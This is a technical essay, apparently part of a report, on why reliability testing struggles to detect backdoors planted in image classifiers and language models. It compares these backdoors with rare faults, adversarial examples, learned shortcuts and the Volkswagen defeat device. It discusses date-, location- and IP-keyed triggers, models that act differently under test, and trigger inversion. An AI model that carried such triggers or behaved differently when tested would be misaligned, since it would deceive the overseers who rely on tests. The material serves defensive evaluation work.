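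Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, included a planted fault in a model of a system in service. In their example, a component controls access to secret files, and they assumed a 5 per cent chance that someone had replaced its software with a version that would at some point start granting every request. An untampered component failed in this way once in 10,000 hours on average, and a tampered one once in 20 hours. Including the possible tampering lowered their summary measure, the system's average operating life divided by the share of systems that end by leaking secrets, from 10,000 to 7,281 hours.

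The result depends on the assumption that the hidden function activates at a constant rate. At that rate, a week of continuous testing would expose the tampering in all but about 1 case in 4,000. Jonsson and colleagues called the assumption unrealistic, because a date or a particular event would normally activate such a fault. They noted that their method can approximate any other distribution of activation times, but someone must first supply that distribution, and the attacker is best placed to do so.

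### Attackers respond to the defence

Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has a fixed operational profile, even for weaknesses that nobody planted. Attackers invent inputs that the owner had not imagined, and these go from impossible to likely as the attackers learn about the system. They also abandon methods that no longer work. Attackers choose their inputs according to what a car's classifier gets wrong, whereas rain falls just as often whether the classifier is good or bad.

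An invented example shows how this can mislead a tester. Last year, nine in ten attacks on a traffic-sign classifier used a lamp shone into the lens, and the rest used altered signs. Lamps succeeded half the time and altered signs a fifth of the time, so 47 per cent of all attacks succeeded. Engineers then improved the classifier until lamps succeeded only once in a hundred attempts. The tester assumed the mix of attacks would stay the same and predicted a success rate of 2.9 per cent. But attackers noticed that lamps now rarely worked and switched to altered signs, so the actual rate was 20 per cent, about seven times the prediction. The repair was still worthwhile, but the tester was wrong to weight next year's attacks by last year's frequencies, although the same method works well for weather.

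Successful attacks also tend to cluster. Once someone finds a vulnerability, it may allow many further breaches with little extra effort until the owner repairs it. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The results suggested that the time to the next intrusion shortened with each intrusion a computer had already suffered.

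Littlewood and colleagues also gave a reason not to overstate the problem. From the owner's point of view, a new kind of attack resembles an ordinary input that the developers could have anticipated but didn't. Both are unexpected, and reliability engineers already deal with surprises of this kind. This is a fair description of the first surprise, but the resemblance weakens afterwards. A sticker that causes a failure may become more common as a result, whereas unusual lighting does not.

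### One trigger across a fleet

Attacks can also make failures coincide in ways that testers would have no reason to expect. Suppose 100,000 cars use the same classifier and each meets ten stop signs a day. In ordinary use the classifier misreads one stop sign in 100,000, so the fleet has about ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent and spread evenly over the day, the fleet averages about 0.4 an hour, and an hour with ten or more should occur about once in 4 million years.

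One night, a group that knows the trigger puts blue squares on 200 stop signs. Between eight and nine the next morning, 4,000 cars pass those signs, and with an activation rate of 95 per cent, the classifier misreads the sign in 3,800 of the cars. These 4,000 encounters make up about 1 in 90,000 of the year's encounters with stop signs. The failure rate for the year roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, but more than half of the year's failures happen in that one hour. Ambulances and hospitals that could cope with ten crashes a day would be overwhelmed, and the company might have to take every car off the road.

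The cars run identical software, so their failures are independent only as long as their inputs are. Testers drew each frame separately from many cars' logs, which is the right way to estimate an average rate but removes any connection between cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for two intrusion detectors facing the same unknown attack, and it applies equally to two cars passing the same sign:

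chance that both fail = (chance that one fails) × (chance that the other fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two cars tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1 stop sign in 100,000 carries a blue square, and ignore every other cause of failure. Each car then has a 9.5 in a million chance of misreading a sign. Both cars misread the same sign about once in 110,000 signs, because a square that makes one car misread a sign will very probably do the same to the other. If the failures were independent, both would misread the same sign only about once in 11 billion signs. Almost all of the probability of a joint failure therefore comes from the covariance, which no test of single frames measures.

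Ordinary causes can also make cars fail together. Fog may cover a whole city, and low sun shines into every west-facing camera. A carmaker can study these patterns in its logs if it records when and where each frame was taken. It can't do this for a trigger that nobody has used yet, and an attacker can choose combinations of junctions and hours that weather would not produce.

The size of the fleet also affects how much an attacker gains for the effort. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses on the internet. Physically attacking all 13 would take close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who found a defect that opens a back door in every server could reach the other 12 with hardly any more work. Similarly, planting a backdoor in a classifier takes the same effort whether the carmaker installs it in a hundred cars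 or a million, but the reward is probably larger for a million. The most widely used models may therefore be the most attractive to poison. If so, an estimate of q from a small trial fleet could be too low for the full fleet, even if it was exactly right for the trial fleet.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to computer security, though many people in the field conclude that it doesn't because attackers act on purpose. They say "deliberate" describes how a particular failure comes about, but the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will happen, and probability is the standard way to reason about that uncertainty. They recall that critics once rejected probabilities for software failures on similar grounds, because an input that makes a program fail once will make it fail every time.

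On this view, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. The owner and the attacker can therefore hold different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. An attacker who planted the blue-square backdoor and has already bought the stickers may put the chance of success tomorrow at 95 per cent. The carmaker, which does not know its attackers, may put it at 1 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues added the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer who sees every breach, including those the owner misses. An owner who learned after a security test that their estimate had been too optimistic could correct later estimates.

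A carmaker that reasons this way can use earlier results on failure-free operation. Suppose it has seen no attack in ten years, believes that attacks begin at a constant but unknown rate, and has no other information. The formula t0/(t0 + t) then gives a 91 per cent chance of another year without an attack. The calculation is legitimate, but its conclusion is weak, and the ten years without an attack would no longer be relevant if someone published the trigger.

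Littlewood and Strigini accept that the quality of such estimates varies greatly. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, and forecasts of mass behaviour are often successful. They consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Teenagers who put stickers on road signs are like the crowds, because a carmaker can count the incidents. A supplier who has planted a single backdoor and is waiting for the right moment is much more like the hostile government.

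Researchers also tried to measure effort directly. Littlewood and colleagues had suggested inviting "tame" attackers to break into a system under observation, and some of that group joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg to try this. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues reported a pilot experiment in 1993 in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. They believed it was the first of its kind, and mainly wanted to find out whether such experiments were feasible. In a later experiment, described in *Security intrusion process* (1997), the researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did.

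In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used the data to divide attacks into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few breaches in the learning and inventive phases and considerably more in the standard phase. In that phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the breach rate were constant. The paper concluded that traditional reliability methods might be applicable. A Chalmers doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), reported more cautiously that statistical tests had shown an exponential distribution to be "not improbable".

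The exponential distribution fits Holm's much larger data set less well. The log-normal distribution was a significantly better fit for the times between intrusions, and the Pareto distribution for the time to a computer's first intrusion. Under a Pareto distribution, the rate of first intrusions falls the longer a computer has gone without one. These findings count against the convenient assumption that an organisation suffers intrusions at a constant rate. They do not directly refute the Chalmers result, because Holm studied intrusions on computers in use, whose attackers may have worked hard one month and not at all the next.

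Neither data set provides much evidence about backdoors. The students were looking for weaknesses in a system that other people had built, and Holm could include only intrusions that somebody had detected. An attacker who already knows the trigger does not need the learning, standard or inventive phase.

Attempts to measure security more generally have also had discouraging results. *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel's 2009 survey of 90 papers, concluded that the validity of most of the methods was still unclear. Researchers had seldom compared their methods with data from systems in service, and had taken many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they held for security. Jonsson and colleagues had also found a "remarkable lack of field data" in their own subject.

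A probabilistic model can be useful even without accurate numbers. Littlewood and Strigini think such models are strongest when comparing designs, since one design may be better than another over a wide range of assumptions. In the motor controller calculation, for example, using three different encryption products lowers the risk of forged readings whenever fewer than half the products on the market are flawed, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the share is 5 or 30 per cent. In more complex uses, such as arguing that a system is safe, they think the main value is often that formal reasoning lets other people examine and question an expert's argument. The survey's criticism applies much more strongly to a claim that attacks will cause fewer than one failure in a million than to these uses.

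### Judging by the worst case

The carmaker could avoid estimating attack frequencies by assuming that the attacker will choose the worst possible inputs. Without further limits, this gives the same answer for almost every system. If the failure region F contains even one input, an attacker can supply that input every time, so

highest failure rate over all input distributions = 1

Worst-case scoring gives a clean classifier that misreads one muddy sign the same score as a classifier with a backdoor. It also gives the same score to a model that is wrong on 1 frame in 1,000 and a model that is wrong on 1 in 100,000, although the second would cause far fewer accidents in ordinary driving. The score does not reflect how hard an input is to find or deliver, which Littlewood and colleagues had wanted to measure by effort.

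The assumption becomes more informative if something limits the attacker. Suppose the attacker can choose any inputs but can supply at most a share q_max of them. The failure rate then cannot exceed

(1 − q_max) × (ordinary pfd) + q_max

With an ordinary pfd of 1 in a million and q_max at 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from q_max. The limit holds for any trigger and any activation rate, regardless of how the attacker learns or changes methods.

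The result then depends on how the operator sets q_max. Basing it on last year's attacks means estimating attack frequencies again, so a limit the operator can enforce is better. If a website classifies a million images a day and accepts at most 100 from each customer, one customer can supply no more than 1 in 10,000, whatever that customer intends. An attacker who opens fifty accounts can raise that share to 1 in 200, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the website checks new customers. A carmaker has no comparable control over who puts stickers on road signs. A daily average would also miss an attack that concentrates its whole share in one hour, as in the fleet example.

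Preparing for the worst case also costs money. Suppose that, for 20 million euros, the carmaker could store the position of every stop sign in its cars and make them stop there regardless of the classifier's output. It estimates that an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening over the life of the fleet and would cause 500 million euros of damage, which the stored positions would prevent. The expected saving is only 5 million euros, so the carmaker would pay for the measure if it prepared for the worst case, but not if it relied on its estimate. The expected saving would cover the cost if the chance of an attack were at least 4 per cent, and the evidence about attackers is rarely good enough to tell 1 per cent from 4.

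Gashi and colleagues took a position between these two policies. They assumed a particular threat and asked how well each design would withstand it, which they compared to the way people often assess encryption. For the classifier, the carmaker would assume that someone already has the trigger and a supply of stickers. It would then compare the car that relies on its camera alone, which runs 95 per cent of stickered stop signs, with the car that also has the signs' locations. The comparison doesn't require a value for q, but somebody still has to decide whether the threat is serious enough to pay for the better design.

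## Planted triggers compared with other failures that tests miss

Every large system has faults that its testers did not find. Whether the carmaker's engineers can reasonably treat a possible backdoor as one more of them depends on how often the inputs that cause a failure appear in tests, how often they appear in service, and who chooses them. The inputs that trigger the blue-square backdoor are almost absent from both tests and ordinary driving until someone who knows the trigger supplies them. Other hidden failures differ from this backdoor in ways that affect whether a longer test would help.

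### Accidental faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In the IBM systems that Adams studied, about a third of the faults each appeared only once in about 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini cite this as evidence that long debugging leaves mostly faults that rarely activate by chance.

A laboratory that runs 100 machines for a year has a 2 per cent chance of seeing any particular fault of this kind. Missing it does little harm, and repairing it could make things worse, since Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the damage a bad repair can do. If a repair has a 1 in 100 chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure a year, it adds 0.01 failures a year on average and removes only 0.0002. But such faults matter in large numbers, because a thousand of them would make each machine fail about once in five years.

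This reasoning no longer holds once somebody learns which input activates the fault. If a server crashes on a malformed request that ordinary users send once in 5,000 years, someone who knows it can send it every minute, about 2.6 billion times as often. The fault is then as dangerous as a backdoor with the same effect.

Whoever plants a backdoor knows its trigger from the start, whereas an accidental fault is unknown to everyone at first, so an attacker has to search for it and the owner may find it first. Testers can also learn about accidental faults from the failures they have already seen, for example with a reliability growth model. Those failures give no information about a planted trigger, because whoever planted it chose how rare to make it.

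### Adversarial examples and random noise

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change is usually too small to affect what a person sees, and it works on models nobody has tampered with. Attackers typically use the model's *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, to shift every pixel a little in the direction that makes an error more likely.

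Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that random tests give some warning of these errors. They added noise to correctly classified pictures, changing every colour value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, μ, indicates how far the original picture is from the nearest error.

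A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Somewhere in that space is a border between pictures the model labels correctly and pictures it gets wrong. If the border is flat, its distance from the picture is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1 per cent, this value is −2.33. If σ is 0.1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, a model that gets 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong has an error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy lies at a distance of σ × √3,072, or 5.54, which is more than 20 times as far. The noise goes in all 3,072 directions at once, and only one of them leads straight to the border. An attacker who follows the gradient moves in that one direction.

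For most of the test pictures that Ford and colleagues examined, the nearest error was about as far away as the formula predicts, even though neural networks do not have flat borders. In one case, a model misclassified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that holds for borders of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors in noise therefore prove that small harmful changes to noisy pictures exist. They recommended noise tests as a check on claimed defences, and found that several defences already known not to work had not reduced errors in noise either.

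The theorem does not show that a model with few errors in noise is safe from attack. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of German traffic signs apart. For a typical pair, they found a small adversarial change for 77 per cent of the test pictures. They then made 2,000 random changes to each of these pictures. At least one of the 2,000 fooled the network for only 0.36 per cent of the pictures when the random changes were up to twice as large as the adversarial one. The share rose to 5 per cent at five times the size and 36 per cent at ten times.

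For a flat border, they prove that a random change crosses it with a probability of at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where ε is the distance to the border, δ is the largest size of the random change and n is the number of colour values. The sign pictures have 2,700 values. With δ at ten times ε, the limit is about 6 in 10 million, so 2,000 attempts should succeed for at most about 1 picture in 800. In the experiment they succeeded for more than a third. Either the real borders curve in a way that makes errors easier to hit, or the attack had not found the nearest error.

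Differences in noise strength help reconcile the two papers. In the example from Ford and colleagues, noise 24 times as large as the smallest harmful change caused only 1 error in 100. With noise ten times as large as that change, their formula gives about 1 error in 66 million. Noise tests are therefore informative only when the noise is strong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) notes from earlier research that training a model to withstand either noise or attacks does not necessarily protect it from the other. Ford and colleagues had found one such case themselves, a digit-reading model that had become harder to attack but no better in noise.

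The link between noise and distance can fail completely for a backdoor. It holds for adversarial examples because a border close to a picture usually cuts off a large part of the surrounding space, where noise has some chance of landing. A trigger can be very close to an ordinary picture and occupy almost none of that space. Inserting the ImpNet trigger into a patch of perfectly even colour changes at most 300 values by one brightness step in 255, which moves the picture by less than 0.07. If a flat border were that close, noise with σ = 0.1 would cause errors in about a quarter of the copies. But to activate this backdoor, noise would have to make about half of the 300 values match exactly, and the chance of that is below 10^-200.

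A backdoor learned from poisoned data usually tolerates some variation in its trigger, so it occupies more of the input space than this. But random noise will almost never produce a blue square on a stop sign.

Adversarial examples also involve no secret. Anyone who has the model can compute them, so the carmaker can run the attacker's method before release and count how often it succeeds. To do the same for a backdoor, the carmaker would have to find a trigger that only the attacker knows.

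### Errors that ordinary use will hardly ever meet

In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers with a limited budget should look for *operational adversarial examples*, which are relatively likely to occur in future use, rather than for as many adversarial examples as possible. They compare the latter approach to spending the whole budget on the 5,000-year faults. They use the term for both natural and deliberate disturbances, but study only the natural kind.

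An operational example has to be realistic and also something that could come up where the system is used. A picture of a stop sign half buried in snow is realistic, but a car sold only in Singapore will never encounter that scene.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) suggests that many adversarial examples are unlike the inputs a model would receive in use. On an artificial picture-sorting task, Kindermans and Staats found adversarial errors almost everywhere, often on pictures that people would find easy. When they allowed only altered pictures that stayed within the task's own range, the errors fell by 90 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between the classes, where the pictures are hard for people too.

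Adversarial training can also worsen performance in ordinary use, as it did for the wheeled robot. Ford and colleagues found that it lowered a model's accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent on pictures with the most severe contrast distortion.

Zhao and colleagues propose a cycle of five steps. Developers estimate the operational profile, then choose starting pictures that are common in use and likely to be near an error. They alter these pictures using the gradient while keeping them natural, retrain the model on the errors they find, and reassess its reliability. Developers need the gradient because sampling from the profile alone finds few errors for the effort. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much the cycle would improve reliability.

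The argument is sound as long as inputs occur by chance. Repairing one error that affects 1 frame in 100,000 prevents 10,000 times as many failures as repairing a thousand errors that each affect 1 frame in a trillion. But if an attacker may have planted a backdoor, testers who use the same weighting will tend to miss the inputs where a sensible attacker would put the trigger. Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious inputs from their research because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe with a distribution over inputs.

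### Shortcuts learned without an attacker

A model can also develop something like a backdoor from training data that nobody has tampered with. If almost every picture of a cow includes grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", but in their detailed account they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intended them.

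One of their examples is a model that identifies sites in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to associate pitches with schools. If it labels a base as a school because the base happens to have a pitch, that is an ordinary error. But an army that knew about this association could build a pitch to disguise its base.

The TrojAI researchers tested how closely such weaknesses resemble planted triggers. They took clean and poisoned traffic-sign models from one round of the programme's detection contest and designed patches to make each model misread signs consistently. The smallest patches placed on the signs covered 5 to 15 per cent of the sign, much like the planted triggers. After the researchers excluded patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, the rest worked about as often on clean models as on poisoned ones.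 Their wording is confusing, but they appear to say that none of the remaining small patches worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

The patches also had to be designed for the model. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Plain black patches succeeded more often on some models. People put black tape on road signs, so someone could activate that kind of weakness by accident.

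Natural vulnerabilities might also make clean models look poisoned. In most rounds of the contest, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. These models tended to have stronger adversarial training, and in some rounds many of them shared a training dataset. Reese and colleagues caution that they have not shown these models contain exploitable shortcuts. The detectors may instead have struggled with an unusual dataset.

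In another experiment, the researchers looked for shortcuts in a model that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of site with 67 per cent accuracy. They compared its error rates on pictures that differed in some incidental way, such as the time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The error rate on pictures from one band of longitudes, which covers most of the Middle East, was 15.5 standard errors lower than on the rest. The researchers picked the most striking of many possible time windows, which inflates such figures, but not nearly enough to explain differences this large.

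The two results may reflect a single effect, although the method assumes that such attributes are independent. If the recorded hours are in universal time, 8 to 9 o'clock is around late morning in that band, when many satellites take their pictures. An army can't move a base to another longitude, so these results are better evidence of uneven accuracy than of a usable trigger. The researchers did not test the football pitch.

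Testers have a much better chance of finding a shortcut like the football pitch than a planted trigger, because inputs that expose the shortcut occur naturally. If 1 base in 20 has a pitch, 1,000 pictures of bases will include about 50 with pitches. A model that labels half of those as schools makes about 25 similar mistakes, which a reviewer is likely to notice. Testers can still miss the shortcut if the test pictures have the same bias as the training pictures. People who know about schools and bases may well suspect this and collect pictures of bases with pitches, but knowing about traffic signs would not lead anyone to suspect a planted trigger such as a blue square.

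The difference between a flaw and an attack may also lie outside the model, in the supplier's intent. A supplier who deliberately photographed cows only in meadows could produce exactly the same parameters as one who did so carelessly.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Some failures are common in service but absent from tests because the test conditions do not resemble ordinary use. Volkswagen deliberately produced such a failure. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with a *defeat device*, software designed to cheat on emissions tests.

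The software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, and those with 3.0-litre engines at up to nine times.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University analysed the cars' in-use emissions in 2014 and raised questions about them. The EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

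If a failure is a drive on which the car exceeds the limit, the failure rate was close to zero in laboratory tests and probably high on the road. After 10,000 clean laboratory tests, the zero-failure bound would have put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which would have been correct for cars in laboratories. Another 10,000 laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, but a few measurements on ordinary roads could have. If half of all ordinary drives exceed the limit, ten randomly chosen drives have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the problem.

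The defeat device was as deliberate as a backdoor, but the special conditions it recognised switched the bad behaviour off instead of on. Nobody had to deliver a trigger, because normal driving produced the bad behaviour. Anyone who measured emissions on the road could therefore detect the fault easily.

A learned model could behave in the same way if test inputs are recognisable as tests, for example because they all come from a simulator. Testers can reduce this risk by drawing inputs from real use and presenting them to the model exactly as it would receive them in service.

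### Triggers that depend on date or place

If a backdoor is triggered by any date from next year onwards, its trigger is also absent from this year's tests but common in later use. If every prompt includes the date and the model is used steadily for ten years, starting this year, the trigger probability τ over that period is 0.9. Testers who drew prompts from the ten-year profile would see the backdoor almost at once. They cannot collect next year's prompts yet, but they can change the date in this year's prompts.

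If a backdoor stays active once it starts, testers can expose it by trying one date near the end of the ten years. If it acts on only one day, they have to try about 3,650 dates. Two prompts for each date would take only 7,300 prompts and, with an activation rate of 95 per cent, leave a 1 in 400 chance of missing the backdoor. The test is much harder if the backdoor also requires a particular topic, because testers have to guess the topic too. Testers also have to change every other clue to the date, such as the dates on files and web pages that the model can read.

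A user's location can also serve as a trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents whose standing instructions include the user's name, location and internet address. The experimenters planted backdoors that respond to a location such as Reykjavik, or to any internet address in a block of 65,536.

That block lies within a range reserved for private networks. If a company happened to use it for its office computers, every request from them could contain the trigger, while testers on another network would never see it. But testers who think of varying the address can try one from each block of that size, and IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, has only 65,536 such blocks.

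### The five cases side by side

The table's last row covers both defeat devices and simple date triggers, because a test sample that matched actual use would expose either.

| Case | Frequency in tests | Frequency in service | Who chooses the inputs | Does more testing help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted rare trigger** | Almost never | Almost never by chance, but as often as the attacker can deliver it | Someone who knows the trigger | More random tests hardly help; testers have to find the trigger |
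| **Rare accidental fault** | Almost never | About once in 5,000 years on each machine, or at will once an attacker knows the input | Chance, until someone discovers the fault | Very slowly, and with little benefit in ordinary use |
| **Adversarial example** | Rarely, except under strong noise | Rarely by chance, but as often as an attacker can deliver it | Someone who computes it from the model | Noise tests give some warning; running the attack finds examples directly |
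| **Learned shortcut** | At its natural rate, unless the tests share the training data's bias | At its natural rate, or more often if someone exploits it | Chance, or someone who notices the shortcut | Yes, especially tests of unusual combinations |
| **Defeat device or simple date trigger** | Never, if the tests use only laboratory conditions or current dates | In most or all ordinary use, for a date trigger once the date has passed | Ordinary users, without knowing it | More of the same tests do not help; a few tests that match real use do |

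## Searching for a trigger instead of sampling inputs

If more random tests hardly help against a planted rare trigger, the carmaker can look for the trigger directly. Its engineers might put stickers of different colours on stop signs, or use the model's parameters to work out which small change to a picture would change the model's output from "stop" to "speed limit 80". Such a search could find in an afternoon a trigger that might not appear in years of ordinary driving. If the search finds nothing, however, the engineers cannot calculate a probability of failure on demand (pfd) from the number of inputs they tried.

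### Testing to find faults and testing to measure them

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares how reliable a program is after debug testing and after operational testing, once developers have repaired every fault the tests exposed. In debug testing, testers choose inputs that seem likely to expose a fault, while in operational testing they draw inputs from the operational profile P.

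Suppose a program's faults do not overlap, fault i causes a failure on a share r_i of inputs in ordinary use, and each test exposes it with probability d_i. After n tests and perfect repairs,

expected pfd = the sum over all faults of r_i × (1 − d_i)^n

In operational testing d_i equals r_i, so testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In debug testing d_i depends on how well the testers guess.

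An invented program has two faults. Fault A causes 1 failure in 1,000 uses and fault B causes 1 in a million. After 1,000 operational tests, A has a 37 per cent chance of surviving and B has almost certainly survived, so the expected pfd is about 0.00037. Suppose the testers search for unusual inputs instead, and each test exposes A with probability 1 in 10,000 and B with probability 1 in 100. After 1,000 tests they have almost certainly found B, but A has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so the expected pfd is about 0.0009. Ordinary users can therefore expect fewer failures after operational testing. If B is a backdoor, though, the search has almost certainly removed a fault that an attacker could have triggered at will.

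Frankl and colleagues compared debug testing with operational testing and found cases in which each was better. Even when debug testing improves a program more, it doesn't provide a defensible estimate of the program's resulting reliability.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) examined a common form of debug testing in which testers divide the inputs into classes and try some from each. This did little better than random testing unless the classes were narrow, based on expected faults and likely to cause failures. "Stop signs with a blue square" is such a class, but testers would have to suspect blue squares before they could define it. The paper also concluded that passing partition tests, as people usually practise them, gives little confidence in the software.

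The zero-failure bound applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from. If the engineers photograph 100,000 signs with randomly chosen stickers and the classifier reads all of them correctly, they can claim a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 for signs stickered that way. The result does not establish a failure rate for ordinary frames, or for attacks that use a sticker the engineers would rarely have chosen.

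### Weighting selected inputs back to ordinary use

Testers can recover a failure rate for ordinary use if they know how their selection differs from P. *Importance sampling* is the standard method. The testers draw n inputs from a distribution S that favours difficult cases, and give each failure a weight equal to the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under S:

estimated pfd = (1/n) × the sum over failed tests of P(x) / S(x)

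For example, the classifier that failed on half of all low-sun frames has a pfd of 0.00005 in the city, where these frames make up 1 in 10,000. If testers choose low-sun frames half the time, the frames are 5,000 times as common in testing as in use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000. In 1,000 test frames the testers see about 250 failures, and the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 1,000, or 0.00005 again, with a standard error of about 5.5 per cent of the estimate. Random sampling of city frames would need about 6.7 million tests to reach the same precision.

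In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, Ding Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) applied the method to cars that cut in dangerously. They fitted a statistical model to lane changes recorded on public roads, then skewed it so that simulated drivers cut in more closely and more abruptly. An automatic procedure adjusted the skew, and the weights converted the simulated crashes into a rate for normal traffic. A thousand simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as roughly 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

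The acceleration depended on knowing where crashes were likely. Closer cut-ins are clearly more dangerous than distant ones, and the recordings showed how often each occurs. A tester looking for a planted trigger doesn't know which inputs are likely to cause a failure. If S never produces a blue square on a stop sign, the weighted estimate converges on the failure rate without the backdoor's contribution, however many tests the engineers run.

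Even if the engineers guessed the trigger, weighting would shrink the backdoor's contribution to τ × a. That is correct for ordinary driving, but for a road where someone has put up stickers, the engineers need the unweighted activation rate.

### Extrapolating to outputs that nobody has seen

Language models raise a related problem, because a model that answers billions of requests may produce an output that no test of a few thousand requests would show. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of such outputs without waiting for one to appear. They used small models of one, two and four layers and asked how often a model would give a particular token the highest probability of coming next. They drew the input token sequences from simple, fully specified distributions. They ran about 4 billion random inputs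 to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They used the model's gradients to search for inputs that produced the rare token, then weighted the results to correct for favoring those inputs. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. In the simplest version, the tester records how far the rare token's score falls below the highest score on each input and fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to shrink by five standard deviations for the rare token to score highest. Under the fitted distribution, the probability of that is about 3 in 10 million.

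Both approaches did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still wanted better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling works only if the search can find an input that causes the output.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, took the idea to full-sized models. For each test query, the researchers estimated an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased. The paper converts each probability p into a score,

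score = −log(−log p)

and, for the highest-scoring queries, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-9, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^-6. If the trend continues, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the forecast is 10^-4 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in a million. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, with up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used for the fit. In one set of tests, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk.

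Such a forecast would be useful to a company about to release a model to millions of people. It relies on a gradual tail, in which moderately bad queries help predict worse ones. A backdoor that activates on a secret phrase may have no such tail. Without the phrase, the elicitation probabilities would be the same as in a clean model, and with it the probability might jump to 0.95. The clean and backdoored models would then have the same fitted line and forecast, just as the two classifiers had identical test records.

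Part of a real trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted backdoors in several open language models and then tried random fragments of the trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three trigger tokens, while another family of models tolerated less variation. When a model has this tolerance, a search doesn't need to find the exact phrase and may get a partial response along the way.

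### How trigger inversion works

*Trigger inversion* uses optimisation to find an input pattern that changes a model's output. The tester uses the gradient, as in the search for adversarial examples, but looks for one pattern that changes the output on many different pictures.

The formula for pasting a patch onto a picture appears in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026):

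x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

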